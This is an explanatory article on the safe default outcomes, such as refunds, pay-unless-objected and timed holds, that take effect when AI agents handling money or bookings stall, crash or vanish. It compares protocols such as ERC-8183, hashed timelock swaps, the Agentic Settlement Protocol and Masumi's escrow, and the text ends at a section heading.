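# Safe fallback defaults for AI agents that hold other people's money or commitments

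## How an agent can stop while holding someone else's money

AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of them now pay for things, place orders and do paid work for people and companies. Any of them can stop halfway because a server fails, a provider closes an account, or an expected reply never comes. If the agent controls money or has promised something to someone when it stops, the people it is dealing with need to know what happens next. A *fallback default* is an outcome, set in advance by rules, that takes effect when a party does not act in time. For example, a hotel might give away a room if the guest has not paid by six in the evening.

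Six kinds of default are common. The rules can refund the payer, pay the worker, freeze everything until a person decides, let the agent's authority expire, have another process finish or reverse the task, or make the silent party pay. The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can tell a stopped agent from a slow one, and on who profits from the silence.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, whose money or commitments are at stake. In a paid task, the *client* pays, the *worker* does the job and the *evaluator* judges whether the worker did it. Any of the three may be an AI agent. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis had already counted more than 138 million agent payments on a single blockchain, Base.

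### How agents come to control money and make promises

*SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions, and doesn't need human approval for each one. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent its own wallet. On a blockchain, whoever has the wallet's private key can move the funds, so an agent with the key has full control of them. If the only copy of the key disappears with the agent, nobody can move the money.

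A spending permission is narrower, because the money stays in the principal's account and the agent may draw on it only up to a limit. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a snack bar maker gives an agent 400 dollars to produce and run a social media advertising campaign. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes token allowances, which let a named spender move up to a set amount, and programmable wallets, which check every operation against rules, such as a cap on total spending, before executing it. When an agent with a spending permission stops, its principal can still reach the unspent money, but the permission stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it.

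An agent may also control money it never holds, because it has the right to trigger an *escrow*, which is money that a third party or a program keeps until stated conditions for its release or return are met. The program is usually a *smart contract*, which runs on a blockchain and holds and moves money by fixed rules. If the agent that should approve the release stops, the money is safe from theft but no one can use it.

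Commitments can also outlast an agent. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, a design for refundable purchases by agents, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) observe that almost every system that sells online first places a hold with a time limit and then makes a firm commitment. A shop reserves stock before shipping it, a scheduling system keeps a slot open before confirming it, and an airline holds a seat until a ticketing deadline. If an agent books a plumber and then crashes, the plumber still has the appointment and the agent's principal may owe a cancellation fee. If a worker agent accepts a job and vanishes, the client may have already turned other workers away. The hold on the money and the hold on the booking also have separate time limits. Mohammadkhani and colleagues point out that unless someone coordinates them, the money can stay locked after the slot has gone, or the slot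 can stay reserved after the money has returned to the buyer.

### Stalls, crashes, disappearances and returns

A *stall* is a delay in which the agent is still running, or its message is still on the way, but nothing has arrived when the other side expected it. Payments stall as well. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, warns developers that a payment marked "settlement pending" has been sent to the network but not yet confirmed, and has not failed. A buyer who assumes it failed and sends a new payment can end up paying twice.

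In a *crash*, the program ends but someone can restart it, and the state it resumes with depends on what it had written to disk. In a *permanent disappearance*, the agent never restarts because the key is gone, the company behind the agent has closed, or the principal has lost interest. The last failure is a *return*, in which an agent comes back after others have given up on it. It may deliver work for a job the client has since given to someone else, or pay an invoice that another process has already paid.

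A case from February 2026 shows how wrong a restarted agent can be about what it holds. The developer Nik Pash built Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent that bought tokens and gave them away to people on social media, and restarted it after a crash. According to *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash published as pashpashpash, a stranger then asked the agent for about 320 dollars. The agent bought roughly 300 dollars' worth of tokens to send, but checked its balance only after the purchase. The wallet held 52 million tokens, nearly all of them from before the purchase. SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441 k memecoin holdings* explains that the crash had stopped the system from saving its working memory, so the new session had the agent's identity files and long-term notes but no information about the earlier holding. The agent mistook the whole balance for its new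 purchase and sent all of it.

Nobody had replaced Lobstar Wilde while it was down, so the damage came entirely from its lost memory. An agent that returns after a fallback default has taken effect would have another problem, because even a perfect memory of the moment before the crash would be out of date.

When an agent stalls, crashes or disappears, the other side at first sees only that an expected message has not arrived. Engineers limit how long this uncertainty can last by using *heartbeats*, signals that an agent sends at intervals to show that it is running, and *leases*, authority that ends at a set time unless someone renews it.

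The client's agent or the evaluator may stop instead of the worker. The client's agent may stop before it supplies the data the job needs or before it accepts the result. The evaluator may stop responding while everyone else does their part. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey and set of tests covering the whole course of an agent task, found that this could leave the worker unpaid in every workflow it examined for work that calls for judgement. Only the appointed evaluator could accept the work, so without its response even a worker who had done everything right could not be paid.

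The payment operator, the service that passes instructions to the escrow, can also stop. In the design by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, the operator decides when to *capture* the money, meaning pay the held sum to the seller. If the operator stops, the buyer can *reclaim* the money without its help once the hold expires, but the seller cannot capture the money alone. So if the operator fails after delivery and stays down past the expiry, the seller loses the payment even though both buyer and seller kept their side of the bargain.

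### A job for 1,000 dollars

Suppose a client puts 1,000 dollars in escrow to pay for work that is worth 1,400 dollars to the client and costs the worker 600 dollars to produce. If both keep their promises, each gains 400 dollars (1,400 less 1,000 for the client, and 1,000 less 600 for the worker). The work is worth nothing to anyone else, and the client gets no value from it until it arrives.

An agent might go silent before work starts, after the work is done but before delivery, or after delivery but before anyone has judged the result. The table shows each side's gain or loss in these cases, in dollars, under the two simplest defaults, assuming any work done is good.

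| Moment of failure | Refund: client | Refund: worker | Pay: client | Pay: worker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before work starts | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| After work, before delivery | 0 | −600 | −1,000 | +400 |
| After delivery, before judgement | +1,400 | −600 | +400 | +400 |

A refund is clearly right in the top row, where the worker has spent nothing. In the bottom row, payment gives both sides what they bargained for, while a refund gives the client 1,400 dollars' worth of work for free. The middle row is worse for everybody because the 600 dollars are gone and the client has nothing to show for them. Moving the escrowed money only changes who bears that loss. Only getting the finished work to the client would make the two sides better off overall.

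The escrow contract may be unable to determine which row applies. Work in progress on the worker's machine isn't recorded on a blockchain, so the contract can't distinguish a worker who has done nothing from one who finished and then crashed.

### What a safe default must achieve

*Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) offers a useful standard. It examines what a protocol can guarantee to parties who do not trust each other and whose assets sit on separate blockchains. In its running example, Alice, a ticket broker, buys two theatre tickets from Bob for 100 coins and sells them to Carol for 101. A party is *compliant* if it follows the protocol and *deviating* if it does not, whatever the reason. The paper makes no assumption about how many parties deviate. Databases traditionally guarantee that a transaction takes effect everywhere or nowhere, but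 this cannot be guaranteed when parties deviate, so the paper replaces it with three weaker properties.

Their simpler protocol relies on escrow and a *timelock*, a rule that allows or forbids an action once a set time has passed. Bob puts the tickets in escrow and Carol puts in her coins. Each party checks what it is due to receive and votes to go ahead, and each contract hands over its asset once it has everyone's vote. If a vote is still missing at time *t*₀ + *N*·Δ, the contract returns the asset to its original owner, so nobody has to vote against the deal to cancel it. *t*₀ is the agreed start of voting, *N* is the number of parties, and Δ is the time allowed for one party to notice another's vote and pass it on. With three parties and a Δ of one day, the refund comes three days after voting opens.

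The first property, safety, requires that in every run of the protocol "every compliant party ends up with an acceptable payoff". An outcome is acceptable to everyone if all the agreed transfers take place, or if none do. Informally, a compliant party ends no worse off. This works well for tickets and coins, which return to their owners undamaged, but less well for labour, because the property counts only transfers of assets. In the middle row of the table, a refund leaves the worker with no transfer in or out, which the definition accepts even though the worker is 600 dollars worse off. A default for paid work has to count what each side has spent as well as what has been transferred.

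The safety property also protects only "compliant" parties. Herlihy and colleagues describe a run in which Bob collects the coins, then Alice and Carol lose their connections before they can forward Bob's vote to the ticket blockchain. The ticket escrow times out, and Bob has both the coins and the tickets. This doesn't violate the safety property, because Alice and Carol "technically" deviated when they failed to claim their assets in time. By that reasoning, a crashed agent is a deviating party, and a principal who did nothing wrong loses the protection when it is most needed. As remedies, the researchers mention a Δ long enough that keeping someone offline becomes too expensive, and "watchtowers", services that watch the contracts and act for parties who are offline.

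Their second property is that "No asset belonging to a compliant party is escrowed forever". The timelock protocol satisfies it because every escrow that a compliant party creates has a finite timeout. The property rules out a permanent lock but lets the designer choose any finite wait, even ten years. The researchers suggest that Δ could be hours or days for deals that take minutes or hours. The escrow for agent payments described in Fortytwo's *x402escrow concepts* allows a timeout of between five minutes and 24 hours, after which anyone may trigger the refund to the client. Five minutes would be ample for a database query, but for the 1,000-dollar job even 24 hours might expire while an honest worker was still busy. A timeout of a month would let a worker who never meant to start tie up the client's money for weeks. Tying up money this way is a form of *griefing*, which means imposing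 a loss on another party without needing to gain from it.

A stricter standard is *bounded failure*, a guarantee that a failure costs no more than a stated amount and ends within a stated time. For the 1,000-dollar job, the guarantee might be that the client can spend its money again within three days of the deadline and that an honest worker never loses more than 600 dollars. Unlike "not forever", this guarantee can be checked on a specific date.

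The third property is that all the transfers happen if all parties comply and are willing to accept the proposed outcome. Without it, a contract that always refunded everyone would satisfy the other two properties but be useless for trade. The property holds only while messages arrive within a known time, and it doesn't protect an honest party that is late, such as an agent that finishes the job an hour after the timeout.

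### Instant payments and held payments

All of this assumes that the money is held for a time between the buyer and the seller, which it isn't in much of the agent commerce of 2025 and 2026. The best-known protocol, x402, is named after a long-unused web status code, "402 Payment Required". An agent asks a server for a resource, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain. Under the "exact" scheme, the buyer authorises a fixed price. Under "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. According to Coinbase, where x402 began, payments settle in about a second and can't be reversed afterwards under either scheme. To give a refund, the seller has to make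 a new transfer.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a standard from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, has a similar gap. MPP's *Refunds* explains that in the protocol's basic "charge" flow, the server receives the funds as soon as the client pays, and that the protocol defines no refund procedure.

Instant final payment leaves no time for a default to take effect. The money belongs to the buyer until settlement, and about a second later it belongs to the seller. If the seller's agent has crashed by then, no one else can put things right. The closest thing to a default is the expiry date that the buyer signs along with the amount, but it protects only against a payment that nobody has submitted yet.

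Changing the order of payment and work moves the risk without removing it. By default, according to OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), an x402 server checks the signed payment, does the work, settles and then responds. A server that fails between the last two steps has taken the money and delivered nothing. *A402* (2026), which proposes a replacement, also says that a malicious or failed provider can keep the payment and withhold the result. Sun and colleagues injected faults into the x402 reference software. With the default order, the service did the work unpaid in both of the cases that tested for this. Payment up front prevented that, but then in two cases out of two the buyer paid and the service did nothing, and retrying did not help. These few staged cases show that each order leaves somebody exposed, but they cannot show how often such failures happen in use.

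The exposure hardly matters for a web request that costs a cent. Mohammadkhani and colleagues argue that it becomes intolerable for appointments, physical orders and freelance work, where the sums are larger, cancellations are common and the seller should not own the money until it has delivered. Card networks have long handled such purchases by placing a hold first and collecting later, and agent payments are starting to do the same. Coinbase's *Authorization* describes a hold on the buyer's funds that the seller captures afterwards, available through x402 and other routes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) identifies two forms of x402 payment on the blockchain itself. The money goes either straight to the agent that provides the service or into a shared escrow contract, which later pays the provider after deducting fees for the platform and the evaluator.

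Other standards cover related parts of a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the principal's consent in signed mandates that include a spending cap. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from Stripe and OpenAI, standardises checkout messages and leaves holds, captures and refunds to an ordinary payment processor.

An instant payment at the start of the 1,000-dollar job would mean the worker could disappear with the whole sum. If the instant payment came at the end, the worker would have to risk 600 dollars on a client agent that might no longer be running. An escrow protects both sides from these risks while it holds the money, but it needs a rule for where the money goes if no further instruction arrives.

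## Refund the payer when the deadline passes

The simplest rule for money in escrow is to return it to the payer once a deadline has passed. The rule needs only a clock and a record of who paid, and a blockchain already keeps both. Nobody has to judge the quality of the job. The main argument for making a refund the default is that the client can get its money back even if the worker, the evaluator and the payment operator have all crashed.

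Another reason to refund the client is that a wrong refund should cost less than a wrong payment in most jobs, since a worker would rarely accept a job that cost more than it paid. In the running example, a wrong refund costs the worker 600 dollars and a wrong payment costs the client 1,000. The worker can also limit its risk beforehand by turning down a job with a tight deadline or by delivering in stages, while a client that has already funded the escrow can only wait.

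### A job under ERC-8183

The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to paid work by agents. ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments, a series of proposals for common smart contract interfaces on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Under the standard, a contract holds the budget for a job until an evaluator approves or rejects the work of the "provider" (the worker), or until an expiry time passes. A job is always in one of six states.

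| State | Where the money is | Who can change the state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client can fund or reject the job |
| Funded | In escrow | The worker can submit work; the evaluator can reject; after expiry, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator can complete or reject; after expiry, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Completed | With the worker, less any fees | Nobody |
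| Rejected | Back with the client, if it had paid | Nobody |
| Expired | Back with the client | Nobody |

The client opens a job by naming the evaluator and the expiry time. It can name the worker then or later, but must do so before paying. While the job is open, the two sides agree on a price, and the client can still cancel without anyone's permission. When the client funds the job, it must repeat the price it expects to pay. If the worker has since changed the price, the payment fails.

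Once the job is funded, the client can no longer withdraw. Only the evaluator can reject the job early, which protects a worker who has started. When the worker finishes, it submits a reference to the work, such as a digital fingerprint of a file, and the job moves to the submitted state. From then on, only the evaluator can approve payment. The client can't release the money unless it is also the evaluator, which the standard permits.

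Approval pays the worker, minus any fees. Rejection and expiry return the full budget to the client. All three outcomes are final because the standard has no appeal process. A client that wants a different worker to try has to open a new job.

A smart contract does nothing until someone sends it a transaction, so an overdue job keeps its funded or submitted status until someone calls the refund function. Crapis and colleagues recommend letting anyone call it. If the client's agent has crashed, its principal, a monitoring service or a stranger can then trigger the refund. The caller cannot redirect the money, because the contract always sends it to the address that created the job.

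This is only a recommendation, so a contract that lets only the client call the refund still complies with the standard. If that client crashes, its money stays in the contract until it restarts. If anyone may call the refund, the caller pays the network fee and earns nothing, so in practice someone has to watch on the client's behalf. The refund is also worthless if it goes to a wallet whose only key was lost with the agent. To benefit from this default, a principal should fund jobs from a wallet it can recover without the agent.

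### What can block a refund, and what it leaves out

ERC-8183 allows an optional add-on contract, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps of a job. A hook might check a worker's reputation before the client can fund the job. A step fails if its hook fails or rejects it. Crapis and colleagues forbid hooks on the refund function because a faulty or malicious hook could keep the client's money in the contract forever.

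The worker gets no such protection, although the client chooses the hook. A hook that blocks the evaluator's approval until the job expires guarantees the client a refund, however good the work was. The sample code in the draft reduces this risk by accepting only hooks on an administrator's list. A worker agent can also look up a job's hook before starting, and if it doesn't, it risks 600 dollars on code the client chose.

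A refund also returns only what the escrow still holds. In one of the draft's examples, a client hires an agent to exchange one kind of token for another. The agent's fee stays in escrow, but the hook sends the client's capital straight to the agent for the trade. If the agent then vanishes, the client gets the fee back after expiry, but the example's recovery steps don't return the capital. If the capital were 10,000 dollars and the fee 20 dollars, the default would return only the 20 dollars.

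Administrators are a further risk. As of June 2026, the reference contracts in the project's own repository, erc-8183, let an administrator pause the functions that users call and make an emergency withdrawal during the pause. The repository's documentation does not make clear whether a pause also stops refunds. A client can recover its money when everyone else is offline, but it still has to trust whoever holds the administrator's keys. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' own design for refundable purchases, no pause can block the buyer's right to reclaim the payment.

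### When the worker delivers and the evaluator is silent

The main objection to this default concerns a worker who has already delivered. Suppose the worker submits good work on Monday, the evaluator crashes on Tuesday and the job expires at noon on Friday. Under the published specification anyone can trigger a refund at noon. The client then keeps the work for free, and the worker loses its 600 dollars. (A client with influence over the evaluator can therefore profit from its silence.)

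The problem is worse when the client is its own evaluator. In the standard's public discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8183*, the user agenttech pointed out that such a client can reject honest work and take the money back, leaving the worker no recourse. The client can get the same result by doing nothing until the job expires.

The draft's sample code lets the evaluator approve work after the expiry time if nobody has claimed the refund yet. During that period, whichever reaches the blockchain first, the approval or the refund, takes effect. If a worker submits at 11:59 and the job expires at noon, the evaluator can count on only one minute to judge the work.

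#### One more hour for the evaluator

The reference code in the project's repository handles this race with a grace period. For one hour after a submitted job expires, nobody can force a refund, and the evaluator can still approve or reject the job. In the *ERC-8183* thread, a developer, Bakugo32 of Demsys, reported redeploying a test version with this fix on 5 April 2026.

The grace period changes the result if the evaluator is slow or restarts within the hour. If the evaluator has stopped for good, the grace period only delays the refund by an hour, and the worker still goes unpaid.

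An hour is also short if a person has to notice the problem. The *ERC-8183* thread records that Bakugo32 later set up two trial jobs on a test network with a two-hour deadline left over from an automated test. One participant looked at the jobs after the deadline had passed and asked whether to act on them. Bakugo32 had already recovered the test currency and opened two replacement jobs with seven-day deadlines. Another developer, Nicholas of the wallet company CardZero, suggested that wallets refuse to fund any job that expires in less than a day, partly because a short deadline can make an honest worker look unreliable.

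#### Paying for finished parts

Partial settlement reduces how much a refund can take from the worker. In *Extend voucher settlement functionality*, yongqjn (2026), a contributor to the project, proposed letting the client sign vouchers as work progresses. Each voucher states the total the worker has earned so far. When the worker presents one, the contract pays the difference between that total and what it has already paid, less fees, and the job continues. If the job later expires, the client gets back only what the contract has not paid out.

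Suppose the client in the running example accepts the first half of the work and signs a voucher for 500 dollars. The worker cashes it and finishes the second half, and then everyone else disappears. At expiry the client recovers 500 dollars instead of 1,000, and the worker's loss falls from 600 dollars to 100 (ignoring fees). The worker has to present the voucher before the job expires, but the client doesn't need to be running at the time because its signature is enough.

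A second proposal later that month, *feat* (yongqjn, 2026), would let the worker claim payment for part of the job and let either the client or the evaluator approve the claim. The client could then still approve a claim if the evaluator stops, but only while the job is in the funded state. Once the worker submits the final piece, only the evaluator can approve the remaining money. The proposal would also add the grace period to the published specification, so that the text matches the code. Both proposals were still open in June 2026.

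Neither of them helps a worker who delivers everything at once, or whose client goes silent before accepting the first part.

#### Separating the verdict from the payment

The operators of Sentinel, a service that scores the reputation of agents, suggested instead in the *ERC-8183* thread that the evaluator be a smart contract. A separate service would judge the work and post its verdict to the contract. Anyone could then trigger the resulting payment or refund, including the worker, who would have a strong incentive to trigger a payment.

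If the service crashes after judging the work, the worker still gets paid, provided someone carries out the verdict before a refund goes through. Sentinel's operators add that the service could run several copies, so that one can judge while another is down. But if no copy posts a verdict before the job expires, the client gets the money back.

Bakugo32's own implementation picks evaluators at random from a pool of candidates who have put down deposits. This prevents a client from appointing itself or a friend, and the risk of losing a deposit may discourage wrong verdicts. It doesn't help a worker whose evaluator crashes, because a randomly chosen evaluator can crash too. Participants discussed a new draw only for the case where the first one picks the worker itself. A new draw whenever an evaluator misses a deadline would be more useful here, since it would give the worker another chance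 of a verdict before the refund. Another proposal in the thread would let an arbitrator review an evaluator's decision, but that doesn't help if the evaluator never makes one.

None of these changes pays a worker for work that nobody judged. In the opening debate on *ERC-8183*, the developer wjmelements argued for reversing the default, so that the contract normally pays unless someone objects, because disputes should be rare in a healthy economy.

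### Two payments tied to one secret

A single refund deadline is enough when there is only one payment. If two parties exchange assets on separate blockchains, each needs a refund in case the other disappears, and the order of the two refunds matters. They usually use a *hashed timelock contract*, which pays the recipient if they present a certain secret before a deadline and otherwise refunds the payer.

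Suppose an agent wants to swap 1,000 dollars in stablecoins for tokens that a dealer holds on another blockchain. The swap goes as follows.

1. The agent picks a long random number as its secret and computes the secret's hash, a kind of fingerprint. Anyone can check that a secret matches its hash, but nobody can work out the secret from the hash.
2. The agent locks the 1,000 dollars in a contract that contains the hash. The dealer can collect the money by presenting the secret. After 48 hours, the agent can take it back.
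3. The dealer locks the tokens in a contract with the same hash on the other blockchain. The agent can collect them by presenting the secret. After 24 hours, the dealer can take them back.
4. The agent presents the secret and collects the tokens. This makes the secret public.
5. The dealer copies the secret and collects the 1,000 dollars.

Neither side needs the other's help to recover its assets. If the agent crashes before the fourth step, the dealer can recover the tokens after 24 hours, and the agent's principal can recover the dollars after 48. If the dealer never locks any tokens, the agent waits for its own refund.

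The agent's refund has to come later because the agent knows the secret from the start. It might wait until the last minute of the 24 hours before it collects the tokens, and the dealer then needs time to see the secret and use it. If *T*₁ is the time of the agent's refund, *T*₂ the time of the dealer's refund and Δ the longest time the dealer needs to notice the secret and get its own claim onto the blockchain, the rule is

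*T*₁ ≥ *T*₂ + Δ.

If the two refund times were reversed, the agent could take back its dollars after 24 hours, then present the secret an hour later and collect the tokens too. Setting both refunds for the same moment is also unsafe, because the agent could collect the tokens just before the deadline and the dealer's claim for the dollars would arrive too late.

Refunds can take longer when a payment passes through more intermediaries. A payment through four intermediaries requires five locked payments, and each needs to stay locked for at least Δ longer than the one after it. If Δ is one day, the first payer may have to wait five days for a refund.

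The refund protects a party that stops before anyone reveals the secret. A dealer that crashes afterwards and stays down for the rest of the 48 hours can lose both the tokens and the dollars, much like the disconnected ticket buyers in Herlihy and colleagues' example. The method also works only for things a secret can unlock, such as a payment or an encrypted file, so it can't prove that a plumber turned up or that an airline issued a ticket.

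### Holding the money and the seat

For purchases like these, Coinbase and Shopify adapted the card networks' hold-and-capture system to blockchains in 2025. Their Commerce Payments Protocol is an escrow contract driven by an operator. Besides *reclaim* and *capture* (less a fee within a range fixed in advance), Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe four operations:

- *Authorise* moves the buyer's money into escrow until a set time.
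- *Charge* authorises and captures in one step.
- *Void* lets the operator cancel the hold and return the money.
- *Refund* returns money after capture, until a final refund deadline. The money can come from the seller, from another of the merchant's addresses or from the operator.

By default, the buyer can reclaim the money once the deadline passes, much like the refund in ERC-8183. But the escrow contract has no information about the seller's stock or seats. Suppose an airline holds a seat until noon and the buyer can reclaim the money from 11:50. If the airline issues the ticket at 11:55, the buyer may end up with both the ticket and the money.

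The Agentic Settlement Protocol, designed by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, prevents this by adding a third deadline, after which the seller's system may no longer issue anything. Software called the connector links the payment operator to the airline's booking system. When an agent asks for a price, the connector first asks the booking system to hold a seat and report when the hold ends. The connector works out the other two deadlines from that time and puts all three into a signed offer. The buyer's agent signs an authorisation tied to a hash of the whole offer, so changing a deadline afterwards invalidates the authorisation. Once the buyer's money is in escrow, the connector tells the booking system to issue the ticket and signs a receipt with the time of issue. The operator uses the receipt to capture the payment.

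The three deadlines must satisfy the rule

*t*_issue + *M* < *t*_h ≤ *t*_e − δ.

The table defines each symbol and gives a worked example for a seat held until noon. The times for submission, inclusion and clock drift are those Mohammadkhani and colleagues chose for their first deployment. The 30 seconds for finality is an assumption.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *t*_e | When the booking system's hold on the seat ends | 12:00:00 |
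| *t*_h | When the buyer can reclaim the money | 11:59:30 at the latest |
| *t*_issue | The deadline for issuing the ticket | Before 11:55:30 |
| *T*_s | Longest time from the operator's decision to capture until it sends the transaction | 60 s |
| *T*_i | Longest time from sending until the transaction is in a block | 120 s |
| *T*_f | Longest time from then until the blockchain can no longer reverse it | 30 s |
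| δ | Largest difference between the blockchain's clock and ordinary time | 30 s |
| *M* | The safety margin, *T*_s + *T*_i + *T*_f + δ | 240 s |

The right-hand side of the rule ensures that the hold on the money ends no later than the hold on the seat, even if the clocks differ by 30 seconds. *t*_h must therefore be 11:59:30 or earlier. The left-hand side leaves at least four minutes for the capture to become final, so the ticket must be issued before 11:55:30.

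The connector may order a ticket only before the issuing deadline, *t*_issue, and only while the buyer's money is in escrow. The escrow contract also rejects any capture whose receipt shows that the ticket was issued after *t*_issue.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues argue from these rules that a seller never issues a ticket against money the buyer can take back before the capture is final. Under the connector's rule, the airline issues any ticket before *t*_issue. The operator sends the capture within *T*_s, the blockchain includes it within another *T*_i, and it becomes final within another *T*_f. Allowing δ for the clocks, the capture is final by *t*_issue + *M*, which is earlier than *t*_h. The buyer can't reclaim anything until *t*_h, and by then the seller has either received the money or never issued a ticket.

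For a ticket issued at 11:55:20, the operator sends the capture by 11:56:20, a block includes it by 11:58:20, and it is final by 11:58:50. Allowing for 30 seconds of clock drift moves that to 11:59:20, ten seconds before the buyer can reclaim the money. From 11:59:30 until noon, the buyer can take the money back while the seat is still on hold. This does no harm because the connector stopped ordering tickets four minutes earlier.

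The argument has a gap because it doesn't account for the delay between ordering a ticket and issuing it. Suppose the connector sends the order at 11:55:25 and the booking system takes ten seconds to respond. The receipt then shows 11:55:35 and the escrow contract rejects the capture, but the airline has already issued the ticket and the buyer can reclaim the money. The margin *M* doesn't include the booking system's response time. A connector could close the gap by sending its last order earlier by at least the longest expected response time.

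Some booking systems reserve a seat only after the buyer has authorised payment, so the connector can't get *t*_e beforehand and uses a cautious estimate instead. If the actual hold is too short for the rule, the connector voids the payment at once and makes a new offer. Some holds are too short for escrow at all. If a restaurant holds a table for three minutes and the escrow needs a four-minute margin, the buyer has to pay immediately.

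### Who pays for a late capture

The proof depends on the operator and the blockchain keeping to their time limits. If a server failure or a congested network delays the capture past *t*_h, the buyer can reclaim the price of a ticket that the airline has already issued.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues make the operator bear this loss because it chooses the margin and runs the system that submits captures. The operator pays the seller from its own pool of money. The seller no longer has to worry about blockchain delays but does depend on the operator being solvent.

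To keep that promise credible, the design caps the operator's total possible liabilities at a fixed fraction of the pool. For example, with a pool of 100,000 dollars and a cap of 80 percent, uncaptured tickets, refunds that sellers might fail to cover and any other guarantees could total at most 80,000 dollars. The operator would have to stop making new offers while the total was above the cap. However, most of these checks run on the operator's own systems rather than in the escrow contract, so the operator is mostly responsible for enforcing its own limits.

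The researchers expect late-capture claims to stay below the value of tickets ordered in any period of length *M*, but this holds only if captures normally arrive on time. If the operator could not submit captures for half an hour and the connector kept ordering tickets, the unpaid tickets would span more than seven four-minute periods. The cap would then have to stop new offers before the losses exceeded the pool.

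All three authors work for XDC AI, a payments company that would be the operator in the first deployment. They report no measurements and have not yet compared the 60- and 120-second settings they chose with actual delays. They plan to run thousands of test purchases with deliberate faults, including an operator crash between the receipt and the capture, and to record how often a buyer reclaims the money after the seller has issued a ticket.

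## Pay the worker unless someone objects in time

The opposite rule treats silence as acceptance. Once the worker has delivered, the client has a fixed period in which to object, and if it doesn't, the worker gets the money. (Under ERC-8183, the same silence ends in a refund.)

The worker has already spent its 600 dollars by the time it delivers. Refunding a client that stays silent would reward it for not answering. If silence leads to payment, a client that wants its money back has to object, so the worker can answer the complaint and an arbitrator can rule on it.

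Most work is probably acceptable, or clients would stop buying it. Suppose 95 of 100 deliveries are good and no client ever responds. Refunding by default would cost 95 honest workers 600 dollars each, or 57,000 dollars in all, while paying by default would cost five clients 1,000 dollars each, or 5,000 dollars. The weakest point in this argument is its assumption that workers would keep delivering good work if nobody checked it.

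Escrow contracts used this rule before AI agents did. On OpenBazaar, an online marketplace, a seller could complete a sale without the buyer once a timeout had passed. *OpenBazaar's Escrow Audit*, a 2018 review by the security company OpenZeppelin, found that buyers could still lock the funds indefinitely and rated the flaw high severity. *Refund Protocol* (2025), from the stablecoin company Circle, fixes the length of the dispute period to prevent this. After that period, the recipient can withdraw the money unless the recipient or an arbiter has already refunded it.

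Circle's contract doesn't require the recipient to show that it delivered anything. A worker that never started the 1,000-dollar job could collect the full price if the client didn't object in time. An escrow can reduce this risk by starting the objection period only after the worker submits a result.

### A job on Masumi

Masumi, a network on which AI agents sell services, pays the worker unless someone objects in time. Its escrow contract runs on the Cardano blockchain, and Masumi's *Smart Contracts* gives an address for the contract on the main network, where the money is real.

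1. The buyer requests a job and receives an identifier. Its node, the software that handles its payments, locks the price in the contract.
2. The seller checks that the money has arrived and starts work. It has published a "submit results time", the latest time at which it will deliver.
3. The seller delivers the result and records its hash on the blockchain. According to Masumi's */payment-submit-result*, this step starts the process that releases the money.
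4. The buyer checks the result. It can request a refund until the "unlock time", which by default is 12 hours after the submit results time.
5. If the buyer makes no request, the seller's node collects the price after the unlock time, less a fee that Masumi's *Payment Contract* puts at 5 percent.
6. If the buyer does request a refund, the seller can agree to it or contest it until the "refund time", by default another 12 hours later.

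For a job due at noon on Monday, the buyer has until midnight to object and the seller has until noon on Tuesday to respond. The buyer's 12 hours run from the deadline, so the buyer gets all 12 even if the seller submits at 11:59. However, the seller sets the unlock time, so a buyer's agent should check before paying that it could inspect the work in the time allowed.

The table shows what happens at each stage if somebody doesn't act.

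| Who is silent | What happens to the money |
|---|---|
| The seller submits no result | The buyer has to request a refund before the unlock time |
| The seller submits no result and the buyer requests nothing | Masumi documents no outcome |
| The buyer doesn't respond to a result | The seller collects after the unlock time |
| The seller doesn't respond to a refund request | Automatic refund or a decision by Masumi's team, depending on the document |
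| Masumi's team doesn't decide a dispute | The money stays in the contract, with no documented deadline |

The second row shows a gap in the documented design. The seller can collect only if it has submitted a result, and the buyer only if it has made a request in time. If both agents crash on Monday morning, neither can collect.

Masumi's documents conflict on the fourth row. In the newest account, *Refunds & Disputes*, an unanswered refund request goes to the Masumi team, which compares the recorded hashes and example outputs. In the older *Payment Smart Contract*, the refund goes through automatically after three days without an answer. Only refunds that the seller has denied go to the administrators, and two of the three must sign the decision. The code sample in *Payment Contract* has the same automatic rule, and the programming reference page */purchase-request-refund* also describes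 a refund that the buyer collects after the refund time.

The difference matters most to a seller that delivers good work and then crashes. Under the automatic rule, a dishonest buyer could request a refund and keep both the work and the money. Under the newer rule, a person would review the evidence first, so a buyer whose seller had really vanished would have to wait for the review. Anyone locking up a large sum should first test which rule the deployed contract follows.

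On Masumi, one objection stops the payment. On Boson Protocol, another blockchain escrow, the buyer has to do more than object. According to Boson Protocol's *Dispute state machine*, if a dispute expires while the two sides are still trying to resolve it, the seller gets the full price and its own deposit back. A buyer whose agent objects in time but crashes the next day therefore still loses the money. But if the buyer escalates the dispute and the appointed resolver lets it expire, the buyer gets the money.

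### Four levels of proof

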